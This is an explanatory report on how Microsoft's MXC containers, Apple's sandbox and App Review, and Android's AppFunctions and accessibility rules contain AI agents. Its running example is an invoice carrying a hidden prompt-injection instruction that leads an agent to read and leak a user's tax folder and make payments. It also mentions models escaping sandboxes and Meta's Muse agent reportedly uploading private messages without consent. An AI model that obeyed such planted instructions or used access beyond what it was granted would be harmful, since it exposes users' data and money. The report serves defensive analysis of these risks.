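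Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents, which have to respond quickly, and session isolation for long tasks or ones that need a desktop. It suggests micro virtual machines for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code, and it cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Under that advice, an agent that handles a user's tax records should run in a micro virtual machine, which is the only kind of container Microsoft still labels experimental.

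### The preview's warning and its removal

In June, Microsoft's documentation warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Some of the policies the toolkit generated were also "overly permissive", and Microsoft promised to fix these before a wider release. The permissive policies mattered because developers could have the toolkit fill in parts of a policy, for example by listing the development tools installed on a computer.

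*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the project, reports that Microsoft deleted the warning on 6 October, the day before version 1.0. The deletion implies that Microsoft now considers the generated policies acceptable, but according to the notes, no container changed at the same time. Deleting the warning also does not by itself commit Microsoft to treating every escape as a security flaw, a commitment it made for the workspace.

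Some gaps closed between June and October. The first preview could not enforce a list of denied paths on Windows, but the later documentation says that process containers do. On Linux and macOS, a program in the preview could also ignore its proxy, an intermediary program that can filter traffic by destination, and connect directly. Now a program that ignores the proxy cannot connect to anything.

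Support for network filtering in Windows is less certain. Microsoft's June documentation listed it as unsupported, and in July Varlock, a tool that controls which sites receive a program's passwords and keys, still told users that Windows did not enforce MXC's lists of allowed and blocked hosts. Microsoft's October announcement says developers can specify network destinations. CodeReport Global still advises them to test the rules on the exact Windows version and container type they plan to use, and not to run the agent if the isolation they need is unavailable.

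In version 1.0, the macOS container also cannot filter traffic by host name or network address, so developers who want such rules have to put them in a proxy. Willison pointed this out on the forum Hacker News and noted that Anthropic's sandbox, which uses the same macOS mechanism, supports lists of allowed domains.

Other commenters there doubted the code itself. One had almost no confidence in it because the documentation read as if written by a language model told to make things work at any cost. Another claimed to have escaped the sandbox but posted no evidence when asked. Others defended MXC, arguing that each system's sandbox is difficult to configure correctly and that developers who build their own tend to do it badly. These are first impressions from people who had looked at the project for a few days, so they are weak evidence of how well the containers would hold against a skilled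 attacker.

The notes still treat MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not a barrier to a determined attacker. MXC is enough to stop the invoice agent if it simply tries to open a forbidden tax folder, but it might not be enough if the hidden instruction led a capable model to look for a flaw in the container.

### Who decides whether MXC contains an agent

MXC is voluntary for developers, who write the policy and decide which parts of the agent it covers. It also places no duties on them for handling data. If the policy lets an agent contact its developer's server, MXC does not control what the developer stores there or passes on.

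In June, Microsoft said that company administrators could use Intune, its service for managing work computers, to require MXC isolation with set file rules. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that on 9 October these policies were still due "soon", and that Microsoft planned them for agents that already integrate MXC. Administrators could not use them to contain an agent that does not integrate MXC, and would have to block it or confine it some other way.

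Spcnet.it lists GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Replit, LM Studio and Unsloth AI as products that supported MXC in October. Microsoft had also announced support in Claude Code, Box, Manus and Perplexity. OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on a user's computer, had adopted MXC by June, as had NVIDIA's OpenShell, a package for running such agents. The developers of Hermes Agent planned to use OpenShell and MXC.

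Microsoft owns GitHub, so Copilot is not a third-party agent. Copilot's local sandbox, which uses MXC, became generally available on the same day as version 1.0. GitHub describes it as a lighter form of isolation that covers processes and files. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports finding no confirmation in Codex's code or documentation that it uses MXC. Codex also has its own sandbox.

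A product's support for MXC is also little indication of how much of the product runs inside a container. In Microsoft's own example for developers, the agent itself runs outside the container.

Home users have no administrator to impose a policy on an agent that lacks MXC, and Windows does not apply one by default. They have only the general protections for desktop programs. Windows asks for approval before a program makes major system changes, and Defender checks for malicious software and, according to Microsoft, prompt injection. If Defender misses the hidden instruction, nothing in Windows stops the agent from opening the tax folder.

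Users with some technical skill can contain an agent themselves. In July, Varlock published instructions for starting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside an MXC container. The user writes a policy that names one project folder and launches the agent through a short script, with no action needed from Anthropic. Most people who want help with their bills will not do this. A simpler option is to create a second Windows account, install the agent there and copy in only the invoice. This relies on Windows' ordinary separation between user accounts.

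### The invoice under a narrow and a broad policy

Suppose the invoice agent does use MXC. Under a narrow policy, the whole agent can read one folder, which holds only the invoice, and contact only its model's server and a payment service. Under a broad policy, it can read and write everywhere in the user's profile and connect to any address. A developer might choose the broad policy to avoid complaints from users whose agent can't find a file. The table adds the case in which the developer contains only the code that the model writes. It assumes, as before, that the model follows the hidden instruction, and also that the containers work as Microsoft intends.

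| Arrangement | Read the tax folder? | Send it out? | Pay without confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agent, narrow policy | No | No, because it cannot read the folder | Yes, if it has a login for the payment service |
| Whole agent, broad policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has a login for a payment service |
| Generated code only | Yes, with the agent's own file tools | Yes, over the agent's own connection | Yes, if the agent can use a signed-in payment session |

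The narrow policy protects the tax folder even though the model has been fooled completely, mainly because the file rule stops the agent from reading the folder. If the agent could read it, the network rule alone would not fully protect the contents, because the agent might still send them to the model's server or put some of them in a payment reference.

With the broad policy, the agent leaks the folder even though every part of MXC works correctly. The user would have trouble telling the two agents apart in advance, since either agent's developer could truthfully advertise that it uses Microsoft's containers.

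Neither policy can check a payment. CodeReport Global points out that a sandbox cannot determine what a logged-in account should be allowed to do at an online service. Microsoft's developer page says that human confirmation "can" remain part of the workflow for sensitive actions, so the developer decides whether to require it. A developer could add it by keeping the payment login outside the container, in a small separate program that asks the user before it pays. The container's policy would also have to stop the agent from controlling that program's window.

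## Apple: the App Sandbox, App Review and agents on iPhone and Mac

On Apple's devices, whether an agent runs in a sandbox depends mainly on the device and on where the user got the agent. Agents on an iPhone or iPad always run in a sandbox, and so do agents from the Mac App Store. If the user downloads a Mac agent from a website, its developer decides whether it runs in a sandbox, as with an ordinary desktop agent on Windows.

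| Source of the agent | Is a sandbox compulsory? | Apple's check before release | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store, iPhone or iPad | Yes | Full review by Apple staff, plus a malware scan | Its own data and whatever the user picks or permits |
| Outside the App Store, iPhone or iPad, where Apple allows it | Yes | Review against a shorter list of rules | The same |
| Mac App Store | Yes | Full review by Apple staff, plus a malware scan | Its own data and whatever the user picks or permits, but not the controls of other apps |
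| A website, Mac | No | Automated malware scan | Most of the user's files, and other apps if the user grants further permissions |

### Agents on an iPhone or iPad

An iPhone app needs the user's permission to reach most things outside its own storage, but no permission exists for some kinds of data. In *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (2026), Gruber points out that even if a user accepts every request an iPhone agent makes, the agent cannot read their email or their iMessage and WhatsApp conversations. Gruber adds that the EU wants to use its Digital Markets Act to make Apple allow such access. An iPhone app also cannot press buttons in other apps, so an agent cannot operate the user's banking app.

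These limits cover only data on the phone. Many agents can also connect to a mail account or online storage. When a user signs in to such a service from inside the agent, the agent gets access to the data there, and none of the phone's permissions apply.

iPhone apps distributed outside the App Store still run in the sandbox. In the EU and Japan, developers can distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces if Apple notarizes them. For iPhone apps, notarization includes a review against only some of the rules in Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, which mark each rule that applies. In June 2026, Apple replaced the references to the EU and Japan with more general wording about "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026).

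### Agents on a Mac

Guideline 2.4.5 requires apps in the Mac App Store to be "appropriately sandboxed". They also may not ask for administrator-level ("root") privileges, download code to add functions, or, without the user's consent, keep processes running after the user quits. The last rule matters for agents meant to work in the background all day.

The developer chooses an app's sandbox permissions. AppleInsider's *How to toggle removable and full disk access for apps* describes separate settings for the camera, audio, printing and Bluetooth. A developer can also switch off file access, and the system then refuses any file request the app makes. Because a sandboxed app cannot operate other apps through the accessibility interface, developers of agents meant to work across a user's apps have a strong reason to distribute them outside the store.

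Developers who distribute apps outside the store don't have to use the sandbox, but some do. One developer on Apple's forum page *App Sandbox* sells the same program in the store and separately, sandboxes both versions, and calls turning the sandbox off "very undesirable". A developer can also sandbox only the commands that an agent runs, as OpenAI's Codex does with macOS's Seatbelt mechanism.

Apple checks most Mac software from outside the store, but much more narrowly than it checks store apps. The developer signs the program and uploads it to Apple, whose automated service scans it for malicious code and signature problems. When the user first opens the program, the Mac checks for Apple's approval and warns the user if there is none. This process is also called notarization, but on the Mac it doesn't include a review against the App Store's rules or require the App Sandbox. An agent with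 no malicious code can pass even if a line of text in an invoice could cause it to send the user's tax folder to a stranger.

### What the Mac's permissions cover

The Mac's privacy permissions are the main limits on an agent without a sandbox. The agent can read much of the user's home folder without the user's approval, because the folder prompts cover only a few places. For example, the Mac prompts the user before the agent reads a tax folder in Documents, but not before it reads one directly in the home folder.

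A further permission, Full Disk Access, gives an app access to almost everything on a Mac. According to Apple, this includes Time Machine backups, some administrative settings, and data from apps such as Mail, Messages and Safari.

macOS 27, released in 2026, strengthened several of these protections:

- **Other developers' apps.** Sandboxed apps keep their data in folders called containers. A program that tried to read another developer's container used to trigger a prompt. macOS 27 refuses without asking, and the user has to find a setting to allow it. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* describes the "open" window, where the user picks a file, as the route Apple intends programs to use instead.
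- **Some apps without a sandbox.** A post that Tsai quotes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that macOS 27 also guards the data folders of certain unsandboxed apps. Its author noticed this when Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, could no longer open Firefox's profile folder. Browser profiles matter because they hold the cookies that keep a user signed in to websites.
- **The permission records.** Apple moved the user's permission database to a protected location, so a program with Full Disk Access can no longer change the user's privacy settings by editing it.

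An agent that operates other apps needs different permissions. Screen recording lets it see the display, and accessibility control lets it read and operate other apps. Together, these permissions let an agent get around many of the file rules. For example, one that cannot open the Messages database can still read a conversation if it can open the Messages app and see the window.

In macOS 27.2, a single switch called Device Control and Data Access covers these powers. Apple warns there that an app with this access can send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and "control any app on your Mac", according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), which quotes the news site 9to5Mac.

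An agent can also get permissions indirectly. A coding agent that the user starts in Terminal generally has Terminal's permissions, and some people, including the technology writer Nick Heer, have given Terminal Full Disk Access to avoid repeated permission requests.

### The Muse incident and Apple's new warnings

On 2 October 2026, Apple announced it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant. It said some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this, and that the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous.

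Apple named no company, but Gruber and Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, both connect the notice to Meta's agent, Muse. Columnist Jason Aten had written in *Inc.* that Muse accessed and uploaded his private messages without permission. A Meta spokesperson said Muse could do so only with both Full Disk Access and its own Messages connector. Aten said he had declined the connector and later found it switched on.

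Heer found Aten's account of the events confusing. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce them and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. If Johnson is right, the Mac's file protection worked as designed, and the problems were the user's misunderstanding and the way Muse handled its own setting. Gruber thinks this kind of misunderstanding is common. Many people know from their iPhones that they cannot approve anything truly dangerous, and they wrongly assume the same about the Mac.

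Apple introduced the new controls on 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. The system now describes Full Disk Access as only for apps that need to copy or scan all of a user's data, such as backup and security software. According to Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, the default button when a user adds an app is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders the user selects. To grant full access, the user must choose "Bypass System Protections", click a separate red button for each type of data, and enter a password.

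Apple also split the switch for controlling other apps in two. Accessibility is for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override is for other programs that control apps. The user can pick which apps such a program may control, for instance Mail but not Messages, and can make it ask every time. An indicator shows when it is controlling another app. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, reports that some early testers disliked the indicator because they could not dismiss it. One found it especially annoying for apps that already had permission, such as window managers.

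The new design still has gaps:

- Permissions that users granted before the update remain in force, so someone who gave an agent full access in September will not see the new warnings for it.
- Controlling an app can give access to its data. In *System & App Protection Override* (2026), Tsai found that the override permission does not seem to include Full Disk Access, but that an agent could still reach some of the same data through the apps it controls.
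- In the November beta, an app could not tell the system which folders it needed. It had to send the user into Settings with written instructions, which made broad access tempting. Apple seems to have addressed this in a later beta with a feature called Private Folders, which lets apps request specific sensitive folders, according to Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*.

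Some Mac users object that Apple is treating ordinary software as suspicious. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, found that few of the apps with Full Disk Access on one MacBook were backup tools. The others included app launchers, a news reader and a football game from Apple's own subscription service. The list also supports Apple's case for new controls, because a football game has no obvious need for access to a user's mail.

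### App Review rules that affect agents

Apps must meet the App Review Guidelines to be listed in the App Store, and some of the guidelines also apply to notarized iPhone apps distributed outside it. None of them apply to Mac programs downloaded from a website. Four of the guidelines matter most for agents.

**Code that changes the app (2.5.2).** An app may not download, install or run code "which introduces or changes features or functionality of the app", or of other apps. It may read and write data only in its own storage area. Apps that teach programming have a narrow exception, but they must let the user view and edit all the source code. The rule also applies to notarized iPhone apps distributed outside the App Store. Apple revised the guidelines in October 2026 without announcing any change to this one.

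The rule is a problem for agents because many write small programs to do their work, such as a script that adds up the totals on twenty invoices. If the script runs on the phone and gives the app a function that reviewers never saw, the app may break the rule. If the same script runs on the developer's server and the app shows only the total, the app has downloaded no code. The user gets the same result either way, but the invoices leave the phone if the script runs on the server.

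Sifaoui (2025) reports in *Apple updates App Store rules on data use* that Apple allows mini apps built with web technology to run inside other apps if they follow the App Store's rules and do not get direct access to the device's own functions without Apple's permission.

**Personal data and outside AI (5.1.2(i)).** Since November 2025, developers have had to disclose when an app will share personal data with third-party AI and get the user's explicit permission first, according to Particle.news' *Apple Tightens App Store Rules on Copycats and AI Data Sharing*. For example, a bookkeeping app must ask before sending invoices to Anthropic's Claude.

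On a plain reading, the rule does not cover an AI company's own app sending an invoice to that company's model, because no third party receives the data. Apple's other privacy rules still apply. The rule also covers only what the developer does with data. If a user agrees to share invoices with a model, the consent screen does nothing to stop an attacker from obtaining the user's tax folder.

**Recording (2.5.14).** An app must get explicit consent before it records user activity, including the screen, and must give a clear visual or audible signal while recording. This applies to agents that work from screenshots if they keep a record of what is on the screen.

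**Undisclosed features (2.5.19).** Apple added this guideline on 16 October 2026. It targets "bait-and-switch" apps, which appear to do one thing during review and reveal another function after approval. Apps that make fake sexual images of real people prompted the change. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that offenders risk expulsion from Apple's developer program as well as removal of the app.

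Guideline 2.5.19 adds little. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) describes the change as a restatement of Apple's existing ban on hidden features. Under Guideline 2.3.1, developers must leave out "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and describe every new function specifically to reviewers. The developer of a general-purpose agent can honestly describe its tools, but cannot list everything users will do with them. Since 2.5.19 concerns misrepresentation, an unexpected action by an openly described agent does not seem to break it.

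### The coding apps that Apple blocked

Apple's rule on code led to a dispute in March 2026, when Apple began blocking updates to some popular "vibe coding" apps, in which the user describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. According to MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps*, which draws on reporting by The Information, Apple's reason was that the apps ran code that altered their own functions or those of other apps.

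Apple's position is logical. If an app can turn into any other app after review, Apple can learn little from the review about what the user ends up running. A developer could also use such an app to deliver functions that Apple would have rejected.

The opposing argument is that the user asked for the new program and that it still runs inside the host app's sandbox. One commenter on the MacRumors article wanted Apple to let agents create and run apps within the existing sandbox and permissions, and suspected that Apple was protecting its subscription income. Generated apps could compete with apps that Apple earns a commission on, but this doesn't show that commissions motivated the decision.

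The sandbox argument is strong for damage to the rest of the phone but weaker for harm within the app, because a generated program could misuse any file or account the user has already given the host app access to.

Developers also can't easily predict which apps the rule covers. In the forum post *Rejected for Guideline 2.5.2*, a developer describes an app whose users share templates for AI requests. The developer says the templates contained only form fields and text, and that the AI ran on a server. Apple's reviewers rejected the app because it "allows users to install apps created by other users". The developer suspects the word "install" in the app misled them. This is only the developer's account, but it suggests that reviewers can treat even a list of form fields as software.

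Two reports suggest that Apple may change its approach:

- Before Apple's developer conference in June 2026, The Information reported that the company was designing a system to admit agent apps while keeping its security and privacy standards. The report gave no details of how it would work. MacRumors thought that Apple might discuss the plan at the conference, but its summary of the main developer session, *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026), includes no such system.
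- On 7 December, MacRumors' *Apple Weighs an App Store for AI Agents* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple had held internal discussions about building a store for agents.

Neither report is based on an announcement by Apple, and internal discussions often lead to nothing. Apple has, however, announced tools for connecting apps to Siri and to AI models.

### App Intents and who can use them

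An agent that cannot press another app's buttons needs the app to offer it actions. Apple's system for this is App Intents. The developer of a banking app, for example, can define a "pay a bill" action and list the details the action requires, such as the payee and the amount. The developer can also describe items in the app, such as saved payees. Apple calls these items entities.

The operating system reads these descriptions. When a user asks Siri to pay the plumber, Siri can find the banking app's payment action, fill in the details and have the app carry it out. The app's own code makes the payment, so its developer can require the user to confirm it first.

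In iOS 27 and macOS 27, Apple added new schemas, standard descriptions of actions and content that Siri can interpret. Apps can use them to add their content to the index behind Spotlight, the system's search feature, so people can find and act on it in ordinary language. Another new interface lets Siri act on what an app is showing on screen.

App Intents serves a similar purpose to Microsoft's agent connectors, but for Siri instead of third-party agents. Apple's *WWDC26 Highlights* (2026) lists training sessions on making an app available to Siri. Apple does not appear to offer a direct way for one company's agent to call the actions in another company's app. Its later headline "Siri AI is now open to all developers", in the University of Washington's *Apple Developer announcements*, probably means that any developer can connect an app to Siri, not that third-party agents can call other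 apps' actions.

An unsandboxed agent on a Mac can use other apps' actions indirectly through Shortcuts, Apple's app for combining actions. The user builds a shortcut from another app's action, and the agent can then run it by name. Because the user has to create each shortcut in advance, the agent cannot look through a banking app's actions, for example, and choose one for itself.

Apple's links to other companies' AI models don't provide this access either. Siri can pass requests to ChatGPT. When MacRumors described the arrangement before iOS 27, ChatGPT could generate text and images but could not access the user's email or other personal information. The Information reported that Apple planned to let users choose other chatbots. MacRumors said it was unclear whether Apple would open more of iOS to them.

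Developers can also call models such as Claude and Gemini through the same programming interface as Apple's own models. An outside model called this way receives what the developer's app gives it and gains no new access to the rest of the phone.

Siri therefore has a large advantage over its rivals. Heer doubts that Apple is restricting Full Disk Access to protect Siri, but worries about the effect on competition. Heer argues that Apple will surely exempt Siri from the requests that other agents have to make, and in macOS 27 users already have to exclude apps one by one if they don't want Siri or Apple's other AI features to access them. Allowing only one caller could be safer, since every additional agent that can use a payment action is another one that a malicious invoice could manipulate. But Siri also reads text written by strangers, so it could be manipulated in the same way.

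The Information reported that some app developers feared Apple would eventually charge commissions on what users do through Siri. Apple reportedly told some of them that it did not plan to charge at first but might introduce fees later.

### Does review before release suit software that changes later?

Apple's reviewers examine apps before release. In an agent, they can check the parts that stay the same from one task to the next, including the permissions it requests, the screen that asks for consent to share data, and any step in its ordinary code that makes the user confirm a payment. They can also try the agent on realistic tasks, because developers have to keep their servers running and provide a working account or a full demonstration.

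App Review also gives Apple power over developers after release, because a developer who misled the reviewers can lose their account. Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, according to Rijo, though that total is not specific to AI apps.

The main objection to App Review is that reviewers test an agent before an attacker has written a malicious invoice for it to read. Reviewers can try a few prompt injections, but an agent that resists those may still follow a different one. Many agents also run their model on the developer's server, where the developer can replace it without sending Apple a new version of the app. The developer is supposed to tell Apple about new functions, but a new model may behave differently without adding any.

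App Review has also missed simpler problems. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified dozens of "nudify" apps in the App Store, as Mendes (2026) recounts in *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*. In April, the group found that the store's search suggestions and advertisements were directing people to such apps. Apple says it had long prohibited them. Some of the apps may have hidden their purpose from reviewers, whereas a prompt injection is hidden even from the agent's developer.

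App Review is therefore much better at checking the fixed code around a model than the model's behavior. For example, reviewers could reliably check that an agent cannot pay anyone until the user has approved the payee and amount on a screen that the model cannot control. None of the four guidelines described above requires such a screen or any test against prompt injection.

### The invoice on an iPhone and a Mac

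The table applies the three invoice questions to Apple's devices. As before, it assumes that the model follows the hidden instruction.

| Agent | Read the tax folder? | Send it out? | Pay without confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app | Only if the user has picked that folder, or keeps a copy in online storage linked to the agent | Yes, once it has read it | Only through a payment service or bank website that the user has signed in to inside the agent |
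| Mac App Store app | As on the iPhone | Yes, once it has read it, if the app has network access | As on the iPhone |
| Mac program without a sandbox, no special permissions | Yes, unless the folder is in a protected location and the user has not allowed access | Yes, once it has read it | Through its own link to a payment service |
| Mac program with Full Disk Access and control of all apps | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can use a signed-in payment session |

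On an iPhone, the user can give the agent access to only the PDF by selecting it in the system's file picker. The agent then can't open a tax folder stored on the phone, whatever instructions the PDF contains. Unlike the narrow MXC policy on Windows, this protection doesn't depend on the agent's developer. It fails if the user has linked the agent to an online storage account that also contains the tax folder.

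The iPhone agent cannot operate the bank's app, but it may be able to pay through its own browser or with a stored card number. Apple Pay would be safer, because the system shows the amount and requires the user to approve it with their face, fingerprint or passcode. Apple's guidelines do not require Apple Pay for goods and services used outside an app, and also allow ordinary card entry.

The Mac results depend much more on the user's choices. On macOS 27.3, a careful user could give the agent access to Downloads, where the invoice is, and refuse access to Documents, where the tax folder is. The agent then could not open the tax folder directly. The user could also let the agent control the browser but not Mail or Messages.

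But sharing the browser gives an agent broad access. The browser may be signed in to the user's bank, webmail and online storage, and Apple's new permission applies to whole apps, not individual websites. An agent that controls the browser could make the payment and then search the user's webmail for tax documents. It might also be able to attach files from the tax folder through the browser's upload window.

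Requiring the agent to ask permission every time would not help much. The request to control the browser would appear just when the user expects the agent to pay a bill, and it would not show who was about to receive the money.

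## Android: app functions, accessibility limits and European interoperability law

Android's per-app sandbox stops an agent from reading a banking app's files or pressing its buttons, except in the three ways Android provides.

| Route | How an agent acts in another app | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| AppFunctions | It calls an action that the app offers, such as "send a message" | Assistants that belong to the phone's own software |
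| Screen automation | It taps and types in the app's ordinary screens, inside a virtual window | Google's own services, mainly its agent Gemini |
| Accessibility interface | It reads and presses the controls on the user's screen | Any app the user allows, but Google Play bans autonomous agents from using it |

An autonomous third-party agent from Google Play therefore cannot properly use any of these routes. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open AppFunctions and screen automation to rival agents by August 2027, and Google has appealed.

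### How an agent calls an app function

AppFunctions does for Android roughly what App Intents does for Siri, and it works on devices running Android 16 or later. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares an app that uses the feature to an MCP server on the phone. In March 2026, a developer writing as utzcoz traced the system's checks in Android's source code.

Suppose a user asks for a reminder to collect a package at five o'clock:

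1. The developer of a to-do app has already written a function that creates a task, marked it as available to agents and described it in plain language. Google's software library lists such functions in a file, which Android indexes.
2. The agent searches the index. It receives a description of each function and the details the function needs, such as a title, a time and a place.
3. The agent's model chooses the function and fills in the details from the user's request.
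4. Android checks that the agent is the app it claims to be and that no company policy forbids the call. It also checks that the agent holds a permission named EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS and has access to this particular app, and that the function is switched on.
5. Android connects to the to-do app, whose own code creates the task and returns the result. Android then logs the call.

A banking app could offer a payment in the same way. This invented example uses Google's format:

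```
/** Pay a bill. The user approves the payee and amount first. */
@AppFunctionDeclaration(isDescribedByKDoc = true)
suspend fun payBill(payee: String, amount: String): Receipt
```

The top line is the description that the agent's model reads. The last line contains the function's name, the two details it needs and the receipt it returns. According to the description, the user will approve the payment, but this happens only if the bank's developer builds an approval screen into the function. Google's overview does not require one.

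A malicious invoice cannot get an agent past Android's checks, but those checks only test whether the agent may call a function, not whether the user wanted the call. In one of Google's examples, an agent finds a recipe in a friend's email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent reads text that someone else wrote and then acts in a different app. If the email also contained a hidden instruction to message a stranger, and the agent followed it using a messaging function it was allowed to call, the call would pass Android's checks.

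The receiving app would also have trouble spotting the problem. According to utzcoz, a request can carry a label that shows whether it came from a user's query or a scheduled task. But the agent supplies that label, and an agent that has followed a prompt injection may still label the resulting request as a user's query.

Users have some control over which apps an agent can reach. In the code that utzcoz examined, Android records access separately for each pair of agent and app, and a user's refusal overrides other settings. The phone's software can also grant a system app access in advance, in which case the user may never be asked.

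The log is of little help after an attack. Android keeps it for seven days, and it records the agent, the app, the time and how long the call took. The fields utzcoz lists do not include the function's name or the details sent to it. Someone investigating a stolen payment could see that the agent had contacted the bank's app, but would need the bank's records to learn who received the money.

### Who can get the permission

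Descriptions of AppFunctions differ on how open it is to outside agents. *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone*, a June 2026 Android Authority article, presents it as groundwork for a system in which AI, "not just Gemini", coordinates apps. Google's overview also begins with a broad description, in which callers can include agents, apps and AI assistants.

Google specifies in the FAQ on the same page that any app can call functions inside its own package. An app needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to find and call other apps' functions. Android grants this permission "only to authorized system assistants".

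Android's source code supports the narrow answer. A comment in a copy published by the e Foundation, which develops an Android variant, states that only privileged system apps currently receive the permission. Another code change in that copy shows two wordings, one limiting the permission to preinstalled or system apps that hold the assistant role and the other to privileged system apps. Under either wording, the agent has to be part of the phone's software, so a user cannot give the permission to an ordinary third-party agent downloaded from Google Play.

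By contrast, utzcoz described the permission as "normal", the level Android grants to any app that asks, but with a separate list of approved agents. The list identifies each agent by name and signing certificate. Its entries come from Android itself, an updatable setting, and a setting developers can change for testing. *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*, a 2025 code change by Google engineer MingWei, likewise requires callers to be valid agents and hold the permission.

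The disagreement matters little in practice to third-party developers. Whether the barrier is the permission or the list, they cannot get past it just by publishing an app and asking the user.

AppFunctions may still be designed to work with agents other than Gemini. Google says phone makers already build other companies' agents into their devices after vetting them, and the description of AppFunctions doesn't restrict it to Google's models. A third-party agent could qualify if a manufacturer installs it as a system assistant, but not if users download it as an app.

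Google also controls which apps' functions Gemini can use. In May 2026, the connection to Gemini was in a private preview with trusted testers, according to an earlier version of Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* (2026). By the end of November, developers could apply to a developer preview and submit their apps through a Google website. Until Google publishes an app's connection, only people on the tester list can use it with Gemini. A bank could therefore write a payment function today that no agent on its customers' phones can call.

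### Gemini's screen automation

Most apps don't offer functions to agents, so Google has also built a way for agents to operate their ordinary screens. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) announced it in February as an early preview on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones. The beta feature, part of the Gemini app, was available in the United States and Korea for selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps. Google said it wanted to bring the feature to more users and manufacturers with Android 17.

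Developers of those apps don't have to do anything. For example, a user can hold down the power button and ask Gemini to repeat last week's grocery order. Gemini then uses the shop's app in the background, while the user can watch in a live view and take over at any point.

The feature is called Computer Control in Android's code. The agent requests a session and names the apps it would operate. Android creates a virtual display with its own simulated keyboard and touchscreen, where the agent can open an app, take screenshots, tap, swipe and type. After each action it waits two or three seconds for the screen to settle. An agent cannot start a session while the phone is locked, and Android closes the session if the agent's process stops.

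The virtual display also limits which apps the agent can open. In the stricter of two modes that utzcoz found, the agent can open only the apps it named at the start. The older mode allows any app except the one that manages Android's permissions, so the agent can't grant itself more access by tapping "allow". A switch in the code selects the mode, but the code alone doesn't show which mode a particular phone uses.

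Android restricts Computer Control to agents signed with a recognized certificate. In July 2026, the Commission found that Google still reserved Computer Control for its own services.

The user may have to confirm at two points. Before a session, Android can show a dialog with the choices "Allow", "Don't Allow" and "Always Allow", the last of which removes the question from later sessions. Google has also designed Gemini to alert the user during the task, before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

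The purchase alert is much more useful against the invoice attack, because the user could notice a strange payee. But the alert is part of Gemini, not Android. None of the system checks that utzcoz describes detects payments, and McCullough does not explain how Gemini classifies a step as sensitive. If the model does this itself, an attacker could try to manipulate it into classifying the payment as routine.

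Screen automation also exposes the agent to more text from strangers. An app function returns a defined result, such as a list of emails, while a screenshot includes every review, advertisement and message on the page.

### Google Play's ban on autonomous accessibility agents

Android's accessibility interface is older than either of these systems and far less selective. Screen readers and similar tools depend on it, but an agent can also use it to operate a phone.

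Google Play allows many kinds of apps to use Android's accessibility interface, but under a policy that took effect on 28 January 2026, a developer may not request it for "an app that autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions". Google's *Preview* (2025), which announced the wording, describes it as a clarification of existing rules.

Google's reason is that such an app can change settings without permission, bypass Android's privacy controls, and act through the interface without the user's knowledge or consent. The dangers are real because an agent that controls other apps can bypass many data permissions, as it can on the Mac.

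Google's reason fits some agents better than others. A user who tells an agent to pay a bill knows about the payment because they asked for it. The developer could argue that the user initiates the task and the agent only plans and executes it, so the agent does not do all three things in the policy. A developer who relied on this argument would risk having the app rejected, because Google's wording also covers "decisions", and an agent that chooses its own steps makes many of them. An app that repeats a fixed sequence of taps chosen by the user has a stronger case, because it does no planning.

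The exceptions are narrow. Apps whose main purpose is to support people with disabilities can declare themselves accessibility tools, which means they don't have to display a prominent disclosure and obtain consent, but Google's policy still bans them from acting autonomously. An agent that helps a blind person pay bills could therefore face the same restriction as any other agent, even though that person may benefit most from it. A separate exception allows parental-control apps and company administrators to prevent a user from removing an app.

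Google says it may also make limited exceptions to its rules on restricted permissions, in very rare cases, for apps that provide a critical feature and have no alternative. It does not say whether an autonomous agent could qualify.

The ban applies to apps listed on Google Play, and Android itself doesn't enforce it. People can install Android apps from other stores or from a website, and developers who distribute only that way don't have to follow Play's policy. Their agents can still ask the user to turn on accessibility access in the phone's settings. An agent installed from a website may therefore have more control over the phone than any third-party agent on Google Play can have.

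### What Play's data rules require

An agent on Google Play must also follow the store's rules on sensitive data. Google's *Preview* (2026) allows an app to request sensitive access only for existing features that its store listing promotes. The app must ask for access when the user needs the feature, explain why, and ask again before using the data for another purpose. Developers may never sell personal data obtained through these permissions.

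Several kinds of data have stricter conditions:

| Data | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| All files in shared storage | Show that the app's main function depends on broad access, and pass a review before publication |
| Text messages and call logs | Have the user make the app the default for messages, calls or assistance, as the data requires, and use the data only for the app's main function |
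| Photos and videos | Use the system's picker, unless the app's main function needs more |
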